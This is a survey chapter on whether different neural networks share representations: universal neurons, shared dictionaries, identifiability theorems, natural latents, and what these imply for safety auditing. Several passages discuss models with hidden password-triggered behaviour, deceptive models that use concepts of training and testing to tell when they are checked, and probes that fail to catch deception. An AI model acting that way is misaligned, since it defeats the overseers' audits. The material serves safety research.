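Nobody can write down the whole algorithm of a language model, so researchers have gone back to matching individual parts across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They chose these conditions because they are the most favourable to universality. If few neurons recur here, even fewer would probably recur between models that differ in more than the seed.

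For each neuron in one model, they looked for the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will correlate strongly partly by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, computed by randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model and searching again. The mixing roughly preserves the layer's information but removes whatever is special about single neurons. A neuron counted as universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.4 would fail.

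In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold of 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues give no principled reason for choosing 0.5, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that most neurons have no close counterpart.

The neurons that do recur tend to be easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. One makes the model less likely to predict a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching off universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse. The models therefore use these neurons, but an auditor would want to certify properties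 far removed from commas and medical vocabulary.

Two networks can have many matching features even if few of their neurons match. Because of superposition, they could have the same features without having a single neuron in common.

### Dictionaries of features, and how stable they are

Sparse autoencoders should help here, because they are used to find directions instead of neurons. A researcher can train one on each model and pair the dictionary entries that are active on the same text. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), earlier attempts by Lan and colleagues (2024) and Wang and colleagues (2024) matched only a minority of entries.

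Some of the mismatch between dictionaries trained on different models comes from the dictionary method itself, so a high mismatch doesn't show that the models have mostly different features. Ognev and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) as showing that dictionaries trained separately on the same data disagree on most of their entries even when only the seed changes. A fair comparison has to allow for this disagreement, much as the permutation test allows for chance. In a hypothetical case where 40% of entries match between two dictionaries trained on one model, and 35% match between dictionaries trained on two models, only the difference of five percentage points would be evidence that the models differ.

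SharedSAE trains one dictionary for several models at once, so it needs no matching. Ognev and colleagues used four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which translates its activations into dictionary entries, and its own decoder, which translates them back. For each stretch of text, all four models share one selection of active entries. Half the time this selection is based on all the models jointly, and half the time on one model picked at random. Training rewards rebuilding each model's activations from its own entries and from the other models' entries.

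The shared dictionary worked nearly as well as separate ones. When each model selected entries alone, the shared dictionary accounted for 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When the models selected entries jointly, entries decoded into a different model still accounted for 74.9%. The correlation of an entry's activity across models was also 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

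These are the same kind of models that look mostly different under separate dictionaries, so much of the earlier mismatch probably came from using separate dictionaries. But a shared dictionary can overstate similarity, because its training rewards agreement between models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of their results. Their better evidence is that written descriptions of the dictionary's entries transferred across models, which the training had not rewarded. However, that comparison included only descriptions that passed a test of clarity. They claim only that one dictionary can serve these four models.

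The shared dictionary has two gaps that matter for safety. It leaves out about a fifth of the variance, which could include a rare feature that has little effect on the average. It also covers features at only one chosen layer of each model, and does not establish that the models compute those features in the same way or use them for the same purpose. It therefore supports the universality claim for features but not for circuits.

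### Which kind of universality does the safety argument need?

If the X in the sharing premise is a particular circuit, the premise requires strong universality. The evidence is against strong universality, even for models that differ only in their random seed.

Under weak universality, X becomes "the model uses some member of a known family of solutions". The sharing premise is then more plausible, but the fixing premise has to hold for every member of the family. It sometimes does. In Chughtai and colleagues' account of S₅, every matrix encoding gives the correct answer the highest score, and so does any sum of encodings with positive weights. No wrong answer can tie with it if at least one of the encodings gives each of the 120 elements a different matrix. If we know that a network belongs to this family and uses such an encoding, we can conclude that it answers correctly without finding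 out which encodings it uses.

Other properties hold for only some members. Zhong and colleagues describe a single Pizza circuit as sensitive to noise whenever the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circle, a weakness that a Clock circuit doesn't have. A robustness guarantee that researchers had established on Clock networks would be false for a Pizza network with the same perfect accuracy. An auditor would have to reverse-engineer part of the new model to find out which algorithm it uses.

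Weak universality could still save work, because recognising a known solution is easier than discovering an unknown one. Chughtai and colleagues hope for a periodic table of solutions to real tasks. The table would have to be complete, since a safety guarantee based on it would not cover a model that used a missing solution. Researchers were still revising the list of solutions in 2025 even for modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock.

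## When does theory say that two models must share a property?

Researchers who examine the inside of a network can disagree about what they found, as they did over the networks that combined reorderings. A proof that a model's outputs determine some property of its representations would avoid this problem, because an auditor could infer that property without interpreting any neurons. Identifiability theory looks for such proofs. A model is identifiable to the extent that its output distribution (the probability it gives to every possible output for every input) determines its internal representations.

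### Equal outputs and equivalent embeddings

The central theorem applies to models whose last step has the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The embedding f(x) is the vector of M numbers in the network's last layer for the input x. The unembedding g(y) is a vector of M numbers for the output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token, which becomes more probable as f(x)·g(y) grows. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, list GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers among the models of this form.

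The theorem also requires a diversity condition, which roughly means that the model uses all M of its dimensions. Given a reference input x₀ and a reference output y₀, the condition holds if there are M inputs for which the vectors f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, and M outputs for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are also linearly independent. The model therefore needs at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and an M on the order of thousands.

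Suppose that two models with the same M give equal probabilities to every output for every input, and that one of them meets the diversity condition. Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for every input x,

f(x) = A f′(x)

The proof is short:

1. Subtract log p(y₀|x) from log p(y|x). The denominator cancels, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Since the two models' probabilities are equal, f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every y.
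3. Write this equation for M outputs whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are independent. That gives M equations for the M unknown numbers in f(x), so they have exactly one solution, and it is a linear function of f′(x).
4. The coefficients come only from the unembeddings, so the same matrix A works for every input. The condition on the inputs ensures that A is invertible.

If the theorem applies, any linear probe transfers without error. A probe with weights w gives the score w·f(x) in one model, and w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x), so the weights Aᵀw give the same score in the other. The matrix was a rotation in the earlier example of networks A and B, but in general it can also stretch the space, which changes distances and can change which inputs are neighbours. Two models with identical outputs could therefore score poorly on CKA or neighbour overlap although every linear probe transfers between them.

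The theorem covers only the last layer, so it does not support a monitor that reads a middle layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

### What equal outputs already settle

Two models that give the same probabilities for every input refuse the same requests equally often and are equally likely to write any given harmful text. An auditor who knew that the probabilities were equal could carry over every behavioural guarantee from one model to the other without considering their representations. The theorem adds only that a probe or another tool that works on the last layer of one model has a counterpart for the other.

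Separately trained models would have equal outputs if each could represent the true distribution of text exactly and reached the best possible training loss. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) presents this argument and gives two reasons to doubt its premise. A model with a fixed M may be unable to express the true distribution. And because the exponential function is never zero, these models give nonzero probability to every sequence of tokens, including many that never occur in real text.

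Training compares a model with data on a sample of inputs, so it doesn't check that two models agree on all inputs. The proof works one input at a time, so if they agree on the sample, and the sample is diverse enough to fix A, then f(x) = A f′(x) holds on the sample. On any other input, the relation holds only if the outputs agree there too. A model that behaved normally on every sampled prompt but differently after a secret password could satisfy the equation on the whole sample and violate it on prompts containing the password.

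### Linear properties that hold in all models or in none

Diversity can fail, for example when a model's representations have three dimensions but its unembeddings all lie in a plane. The coordinate perpendicular to the plane then has no effect on any output probability, so it can take any value. It might perfectly encode whether a prompt is dangerous in one model but contain noise in another model with the same outputs. A probe fitted to labelled prompts in the first model could rely on this coordinate, and it would then fail in the second.

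Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases. They project the embeddings and unembeddings onto the subspaces that contribute to the output probabilities, and call the dimension of these subspaces the model's effective complexity. Two models have the same output distribution if and only if their effective complexities are equal and their projected embeddings and projected unembeddings are each related by an invertible linear map, with the two maps together preserving every dot product. The models can differ in M but must share a vocabulary.

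They use this to ask which linear properties two models with the same outputs must share. Their version of linear probing starts from a text s, a question q and a few possible replies. For example, q might be "Is the text written in English?" and the replies "yes" and "no". A model can be linearly probed for q if there are weights W and b such that, for every text s,

softmax(W f(s) + b)ᵢ = p(yᵢ | s followed by q)

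where the probabilities on the right are rescaled to sum to 1 over the chosen replies, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The probe looks at the text alone and predicts how the model would answer if someone asked the question.

Such a probe exists if the model represents the question linearly, meaning that appending q multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, at least in the directions that matter for the reply. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the directions involved all lie in the subspaces that affect the outputs, then either every model with a given output distribution has this property or none does. This is because models with the same output distribution differ in those directions only by an invertible linear map, which keeps linear relations linear.

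This would mean an auditor has to find the property only once. Suppose the question is "Is this a request for a weapon?" and a linear probe on one model predicts its answer from the prompt alone, using only directions that affect the outputs. Every model with the same output distribution then has such a probe, even if its embeddings are a different size. The probe's weights still have to be translated or refitted for each model.

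However, the probe predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong. If the model would falsely answer "no" about some weapons requests, a probe that satisfies the equation also returns "no" for them. The result is therefore of limited use for catching deception, where the auditor wants a probe that disagrees with the model's answer when that answer is false.

Two models with equal outputs need not share every linear property. Researchers often find that, in a model's representations, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theory guarantees that such steps stay parallel only within the subspace that affects the outputs. However, Marconato and colleagues note that the parallels show up in plots of the full vectors, where large distortions outside the subspace would hide them. So real models are more regular than equal outputs require. Marconato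 and colleagues suggest that this may be because the diversity condition happens to hold, or because the architecture or training algorithm favours regular solutions.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

The output distributions of real models are at best nearly equal, and the usual measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It sums p(y|x) · log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)) over the outputs for each input, then averages the result over inputs. It is zero only if the two distributions match. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map relates their embeddings.

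Their construction is easy to picture in two dimensions. Imagine a classifier that sorts prompts into four topics. The unembeddings are four arrows of length ρ that start at the centre of a compass:

| Direction | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | poisons | poisons |
| East | cookery | cookery |
| West | explosives | gardening |
| South | gardening | explosives |

Each prompt is a point at distance 1 from the centre, and its most probable topic is the one whose arrow is closest in angle. In Model 2, the explosives and gardening arrows trade places. Every prompt about those two topics rotates a quarter turn with its arrow, so the angle between them stays the same. The other prompts stay where they are.

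Both models give the correct topic exactly the same probability and differ only in how they divide the rest. For example, when ρ = 18, a prompt about explosives might lie 30 degrees from its arrow, on the side nearer to poisons in model 1. Both models then give explosives a probability of 99.86%, but nearly all of the remaining 0.14% goes to poisons in model 1 and to gardening in model 2. The KL divergence for this prompt is about 0.034. Doubling the length of the arrows reduces it to about 0.00009 without moving the prompts, so the two sets of embeddings are as different as before.

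No linear map can turn one set into the other. In model 1, a prompt about poisons and a prompt about explosives can lie 2 degrees apart, on either side of the north-west diagonal. In model 2, the same prompts are 92 degrees apart. A linear map is continuous, so it can't move prompts that lie arbitrarily close together to positions a quarter turn apart.

The swap also makes a linear safety probe fail. In model 1 the dangerous topics, poisons and explosives, are neighbours, and a straight line from south-west to north-east separates them from cookery and gardening. In model 2 poisons and explosives lie on opposite sides of the centre, with the harmless topics between them, and no straight line separates the two groups. So a linear property can hold in one model and fail in another whose outputs are almost the same.

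Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built this way. The last column of the table shows the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the two sets of embeddings and near 0 when they have almost no linear relation.

| Length of the unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
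| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction also shows that low training loss does not guarantee that a linear map relates two models' embeddings. If every input in the data has only one correct label, both models can bring their loss arbitrarily close to zero without such a map existing.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings. It is weaker evidence that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee them, because the two models' outputs differed,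 with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Such rearrangements may also be more common when ten clusters have to fit into a plane than in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

### A stricter distance and its price

The KL divergence misses the swap because it multiplies each difference by the output's probability. In the example with ρ = 18, the two models' log-probabilities for poisons differ by about 25, but that difference counts with a weight of only 0.0014. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance in which improbable outputs count in full. Its main term is

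max over y of SD[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ]

Here SD is the standard deviation over inputs, ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) in the first model, and ψ′(y) is the same quantity in the second. ψ and ψ′ put both models on a common scale. The full distance also includes a similar term for the reference output, terms that exchange the roles of inputs and outputs, and small terms that make it a proper metric. In the simulated pairs, the full distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

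With this distance, closeness does carry over to the embeddings. If two models are within ε of each other, and certain matrices built from their embeddings and unembeddings are invertible, then

dissimilarity ≤ 2Mε

The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the embeddings after a linear change of coordinates that depends on the unembeddings.

For M = 4,096, a plausible width for a language model, bringing the bound down to 0.1 requires ε ≤ 0.1/8,192, or about 0.000012. For each output y, the correlation over all inputs between the two models' log-ratios, log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), must then be at least 1 − 2ε², or about 0.9999999997, even for tokens that almost never come next. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to meet this standard, and an auditor could hardly confirm it from a sample of prompts.

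The CIFAR-10 models failed it by a wide margin, even with M = 2. Their distance of about 1.55 gives a bound of 6.2, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. But Nielsen and colleagues found that the actual dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound as the distance increased, and they conjecture that someone could prove a tighter one.

Their other experiment was more encouraging. They trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with up to twenty random seeds for each of five layer widths between 16 and 256. Wider networks were closer to one another in the stricter distance and had more similar embeddings. If this held at scale, large models might be alike for reasons that the worst-case bound doesn't capture. However, this is an observed trend rather than a proof, and it comes from two-dimensional embeddings on an artificial task.

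### Features forced by symmetry

Symmetry in a task can also force two models to share features, and the identifiability theorem explains how. In the modular addition task with 59 numbers, raising a by 1 raises the correct answer by 1. Suppose that a network respects this exactly, so that p(c + 1 | a + 1, b) = p(c | a, b) for all numbers. Shifting the network's inputs and answers together then produces a second model with the same output distribution, and it follows from the theorem that

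f(a + 1, b) = A f(a, b)

for a single matrix A. After 59 steps a is back where it started, so A⁵⁹ is the identity. In suitable coordinates, a real matrix with this property rotates certain planes by multiples of 1/59 of a full turn and leaves any other directions alone. The last layer must therefore arrange the sums in circles, whatever the architecture of the network. If the layer has more dimensions than the diversity condition allows, the conclusion still holds for the part that affects the outputs.

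The output distribution also determines which circles the network uses. Two networks that use different frequencies must assign different probabilities to some answers, even if both always rank the correct one highest. This fits weak universality, since the symmetry determines the family of solutions but not which of them a network uses. It is also compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that most transformers didn't arrange the individual numbers in circles, because the argument is about the last layer. Few natural language tasks have an exact symmetry, so this argument probably covers little that a safety auditor would want to check.

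### More data and the same function

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* derives convergence from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of a model's parameters and updates it with each new piece of data. As the data grow, this distribution concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true data distribution. According to the paper, sufficiently expressive models must then learn the same underlying function, which aligns their representations.

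The argument depends on what "the same function" means. With finite data, the learned distributions would be close to the truth but not equal to it. If "close" means a small KL divergence, the compass example shows that closeness alone doesn't guarantee aligned embeddings. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian updating, so applying the result to real networks would require a further argument.

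The paper also proves a "disunion theorem". Models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn provably distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. This complicates the safety argument because a new frontier model will often be better at approximating the data than the older models researchers have studied. If the theorem applies to such models, more data would make the new model's representations less similar to those of the older models.

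### Models of the world with hidden states

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies an abstract model of what neural networks might contain, rather than the networks themselves. This model, a transducer, is a system with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Its interface is the set of probabilities of every output sequence given every action sequence. One example in the paper has two states and alternates between outputting 0 and 1 as long as it receives the action "continue". The action "stay" keeps it in its current state for a step.

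A four-state transducer can have the same interface as this one with each state duplicated. Merging the duplicates gives back the two-state version, and Cifuentes calls such a merging a reduction. If every transducer with a given interface reduced to the same smallest one, that smallest transducer would be a structure that they all share. He allows a small error δ at each step and asks whether a shared structure exists when interfaces are equal or nearly equal. The answer depends on the type of transducer:

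- With ordinary transducers, there can be no shared structure at all. Cifuentes gives a simple interface for which no implementation is a common reduction of all the others, for any error δ below 1. If implementations of nearby interfaces also count, no transducer is a common reduction for any δ below 1/2.
- In a linear transducer, the state is a vector and each step multiplies it by a matrix. The smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, as in the identifiability theorem. If two interfaces are within a small enough ε of each other, one smallest version reduces to the other with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the interface. This requires an interface that a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce.
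- In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what the past actions and outputs already give. Here too each interface has a unique smallest version, but small differences can destroy the similarity. Cifuentes constructs interfaces that differ by only 2⁻ⁿ, yet any reduction between their smallest predictive versions has an error of at least 1/2.

The predictive case fails because of rare histories. Two systems can behave almost identically on average but differ completely after one very improbable sequence of events, and the states they reach after that sequence have nothing in common. Cifuentes restores the result with a distance that compares the systems after every possible history, however improbable. If this distance is small enough compared with the differences between the system's own states, the smallest versions match to within the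 same small error. An auditor would face the same difficulty with two models that respond alike except after an unusual series of prompts, and testing every series is not feasible.

Unlike the identifiability theorem, the positive result for linear transducers still holds when the outputs differ slightly. But Cifuentes builds the smallest linear transducer from the interface itself. Its state after a given history is the list of probabilities of that history followed by each possible continuation, so it is unsurprising that nearly equal probabilities give nearly equal lists. Whether the result applies to a neural network depends on whether its activations contain this smallest transducer rather than a larger or differently organised one.

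Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states inside transformers, but he knows of none that found linear transducers there. He suspects that networks tend to learn linear ones because their activations are already vectors. To test this, he proposes training networks on data from a known linear transducer and looking for it in their activations.

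## Would the shared concepts be human concepts?

The identifiability theorems compare one model with another, so they can't show that either model has the concept an auditor has in mind. Two models might agree perfectly on a boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" requests that no person would draw. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the shared concepts to be human ones, because it predicts that people and networks will arrive at about the same summaries of the world. Whether those summaries include human values is more controversial.

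### Finding human values inside a predictive model

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) considers whether AI systems could come to pursue human values even if developers continue with ordinary methods. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could say where. Predicting people well is therefore not enough to make an AI pursue their values, because someone still has to identify those values within the model.

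Concepts seem easier to point to in neural networks. These networks also learn to predict, but they often represent a concept like "tree" as a single neuron or a direction in the activations. Wentworth thinks this happens because a network can't pass unlimited detail from one part to another, so it relies on summaries. He argues that human values could be represented this way too, even if they seem too arbitrary. They are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but a tree is an equally messy product of evolution, and he thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values in some simple form.

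The next step is to make a system act on that representation. Human feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth imagines a learner that receives noisy feedback and has access to a predictive model that already contains a concept of human values. The learner could easily fit the feedback by using that concept, but it could fit it even better by modelling how people produced the feedback, including their mistakes. The data must therefore be good enough to point the learner to human values but too poor to reveal how the feedback was produced, and he concedes that such data may not exist. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming that the first one succeeds.

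Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and Wentworth's overall figure is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expects is deception, which could arise without any intent to deceive, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to work are selecting for the appearance of working. Researchers could instead search the network for its representation of values, but they don't know what kind of object they are looking for and might not recognise it. The long-term figure is lower because the plan relies on the first aligned system to align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that the first one was aligned.

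Another writer's later post, *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, raises the estimate to about 30%. All these numbers are personal judgements. Convergence is mainly relevant to the 70% estimate, but most of Wentworth's doubt is about the other step.

### When one agent's concept translates into another's

The claim about summaries can be made more exact. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents called Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

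- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas, we can infer the temperature from either one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the other.

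Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. When the conditions hold exactly, the argument is short:

1. If Alice's latent is natural, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
2. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
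3. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. Bob's latent therefore leaves just one possible value for Alice's.
4. For the converse, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂. Alice's latent can be a function of both only if each observation determines it, which is redundancy.

The theorem requires less agreement than the identifiability theorem, since it covers only two observations. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the function from Bob's latent to Alice's need not be linear and can be arbitrarily complicated. Bob could store X₁ in encrypted form and still satisfy the theorem, even though a linear probe of his representation would not find it. Applying the theorem to a neural network would also require showing that the network's activations account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

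### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell allow approximate natural latents, since interesting exact ones are rare. They discuss 1,000 rolls of a biased die, but a coin makes the arithmetic easier. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips of a coin with an unknown bias (its probability of heads), and let X₂ be the next 500. The candidate latent is the bias.

Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows that the bias is 0.6 learns nothing more about the second half by seeing the first. Redundancy holds only approximately, because each half gives only an estimate of the bias. An estimate of a bias p from n flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.022 for p = 0.6 and n = 500. Halves with 293 and 306 heads, for example, give estimates of 0.586 and 0.612. Two people who each saw one half would agree that the bias is near 0.6 but not on its third decimal place.

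Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth improves redundancy. If the true bias is 0.6, either half gives the right rounded value about 98% of the time. But rounding makes mediation worse, because someone who knows only that the bias is between 0.55 and 0.65 can still use the first half to estimate it more precisely, and so predict the second half better.

The total number of heads fails more badly. If we know there were 599 heads in all and 293 in the first half, the second half must have had 306, so the halves are not independent given the total. The discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math* therefore recommends a slightly random latent. This latent is a random draw from the biases that the flips make plausible, rather than the observed frequency, and the noise hides the exact count.

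Splitting the flips into halves matters because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also note that their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

They measure the errors in bits. If a latent satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and another satisfies redundancy with error ε_red for each observation, then knowing the first leaves at most

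ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about the second. In their numerical example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Each batch nearly always reveals the other's majority, because the two disagree only when the bias is close to one half. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question whose two answers are equally likely.

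### Where the theorem stops

These error terms allow Alice's and Bob's latents to be imperfect, but they must still agree about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that even a small disagreement can lead to very different latents. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the message arrives intact, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty.

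This may not be a defect. Commenters on the post point out that one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject, so perhaps concepts should sometimes change after a small amount of evidence. It is still a problem for an auditor, because a difference too improbable to appear in any test could give two models very different concepts. The rare histories in Cifuentes's transducers pose a similar problem. Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this by constructing a different pair of latents. These still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within roughly 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. The bound in their general result grows with the number of observed variables.

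The connection between the theorem's strict latents and the slightly random kind is also unsettled. When *Natural Latents* came out, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that an approximate latent of the random kind always implies a strict one, but they later added a note to the online version reporting a fatal flaw in the proof. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood also found an error in a result about resampling latents. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the resampling result with a different measure of error, but Lorell is unsure whether that measure is the right one. The translation theorem does not depend on these results.

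A bigger gap for safety is that the theorem doesn't show which concepts are natural latents. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* calls it an open question which properties of environments and agents produce many of them. To apply the conditions to human values, we would have to choose the observations. If X₁ and X₂ were the conduct of two people, each person's conduct alone would have to reveal the values of both, which fails whenever they disagree. A weaker condition requires only that dropping any one observation makes little difference. The average values of a large population could satisfy it, since leaving out one person barely changes an average. But an average can hide disagreements between cultures, and a safety decision may depend on those disagreements.

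### Shared pressures instead of shared reality

Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because both have to move quickly through water. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The convergent abstraction hypothesis, put forward in May 2026, is that learners likewise arrive at the same concepts when they have similar data, similar tasks and a similar need to compress what they store. It is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis because the shared concepts may reflect the learners' circumstances more than the structure of the world. The shark's shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, have a very different shape.

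If this is right, agreement could break down when a learner's design changes or when someone optimises hard against the concept. Image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but an attacker can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster by changing the pixels so slightly that people barely notice. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For instance, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white areas as snow. The pictures contained enough information for a classifier to learn something closer to the human concept, but it needed a particular design to do so.

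A model's concept of goodness could have the same weakness. It might match the human concept in nearly every ordinary case but differ from it on the actions a powerful system finds when it searches for the highest score.

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that the two hypotheses describe the same phenomenon. Wings have evolved several times because the physics of flight permits few designs, so their convergence reflects a fact about the world. This argument is persuasive for temperature, where the natural latent conditions explain why learners would agree. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for goodness. Until someone does, an engineer arguing from convergence should define "well-trained" models narrowly, specifying their architecture, data and training pressures, because the shared concept may depend on all of them.

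### The world as people record it

Another objection is that models may be converging on the human-scale world as humans record it, because people decide what goes into the training data. Photographs mostly show objects of roughly human size, satellites carry instruments that people designed to answer their own questions, and medical scans reflect the diagnostic categories of human medicine. One reply is that sufficiently varied data would cancel out the peculiarities of each source, but it would not remove any bias that all human measurements share.

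The history of physics is another reason for doubt. In Newton's theory mass is conserved, additive and the same for every observer, and no single quantity in relativity has all three properties. The old concept overlaps with the newer ones without matching any of them, so a better model of the world needn't preserve the concepts of a worse one. Wentworth and Lorell give a partial answer. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the dependence between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new latents. This result guarantees that an old concept carries over only where the old theory's predictions were correct.

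The objection weakens claims about reality more than claims about safety. An auditor wants a model's concept of harm to match the human one, and convergence on the human record would help even if that record misrepresents reality. There is more reason to worry about systems that learn mostly from something else, such as trial and error in a simulated environment.

### What is a shared direction about?

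Even if the record were perfect, similar geometry would not settle what a representation is about. The disjunction problem, discussed earlier, leaves open whether a direction that responds to both lies and fiction represents lying. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) looks to the philosophy of mind for a solution.

Teleosemantic theories hold that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so it is in error when something else triggers it. In the classical versions, that function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, learning and feedback can also supply the function, and what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

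If a representation's content depends on how a model uses it, a safety argument that relies on similarity has a problem. Suppose two models share a direction that responds to threats, but one uses it to warn users and the other uses it to make the dialogue in thrillers more menacing. The direction may represent different things in the two models, and neither CKA nor neighbour overlap would show the difference. The natural latent conditions don't help either, because they describe only probabilities. An auditor would have to trace what later layers do with the direction in each model, which is slow work that convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

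*The Concept of Representation in ML* criticizes the claim that models recover the structure of reality, but accepts the weaker claim that they develop similar useful structures. Similar structures may be enough for a simple monitor. A probe that flags bomb instructions can work without a theory of what the model's representations mean, if it responds to the right inputs in deployment as well as in testing.

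### A concept that could help a deceptive model

If all these objections fail and models acquire human concepts easily, they would probably also acquire the concepts of training, of being tested and of what human raters approve of, since people readily learn these. A model that pursued some other goal while appearing to comply would need these concepts to know what its developers wanted and when they were checking. A natural concept of the training process could therefore help a deceptive model as much as an honest one.

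It could also interfere with the second step of alignment by default. If raters give the feedback, "what raters approve of" fits that feedback better than "what is good for people", and a learner that has both concepts may adopt the first.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also supports a more hopeful argument. If a model already has a simple concept of the goal its developers intend, training may give it that goal instead of a poor substitute, and the model would then have no reason to deceive anyone. The hypothesis doesn't determine which effect is stronger, because it is about the concepts a model has, not the goals the model uses them for.

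## Do models with shared representations behave alike?

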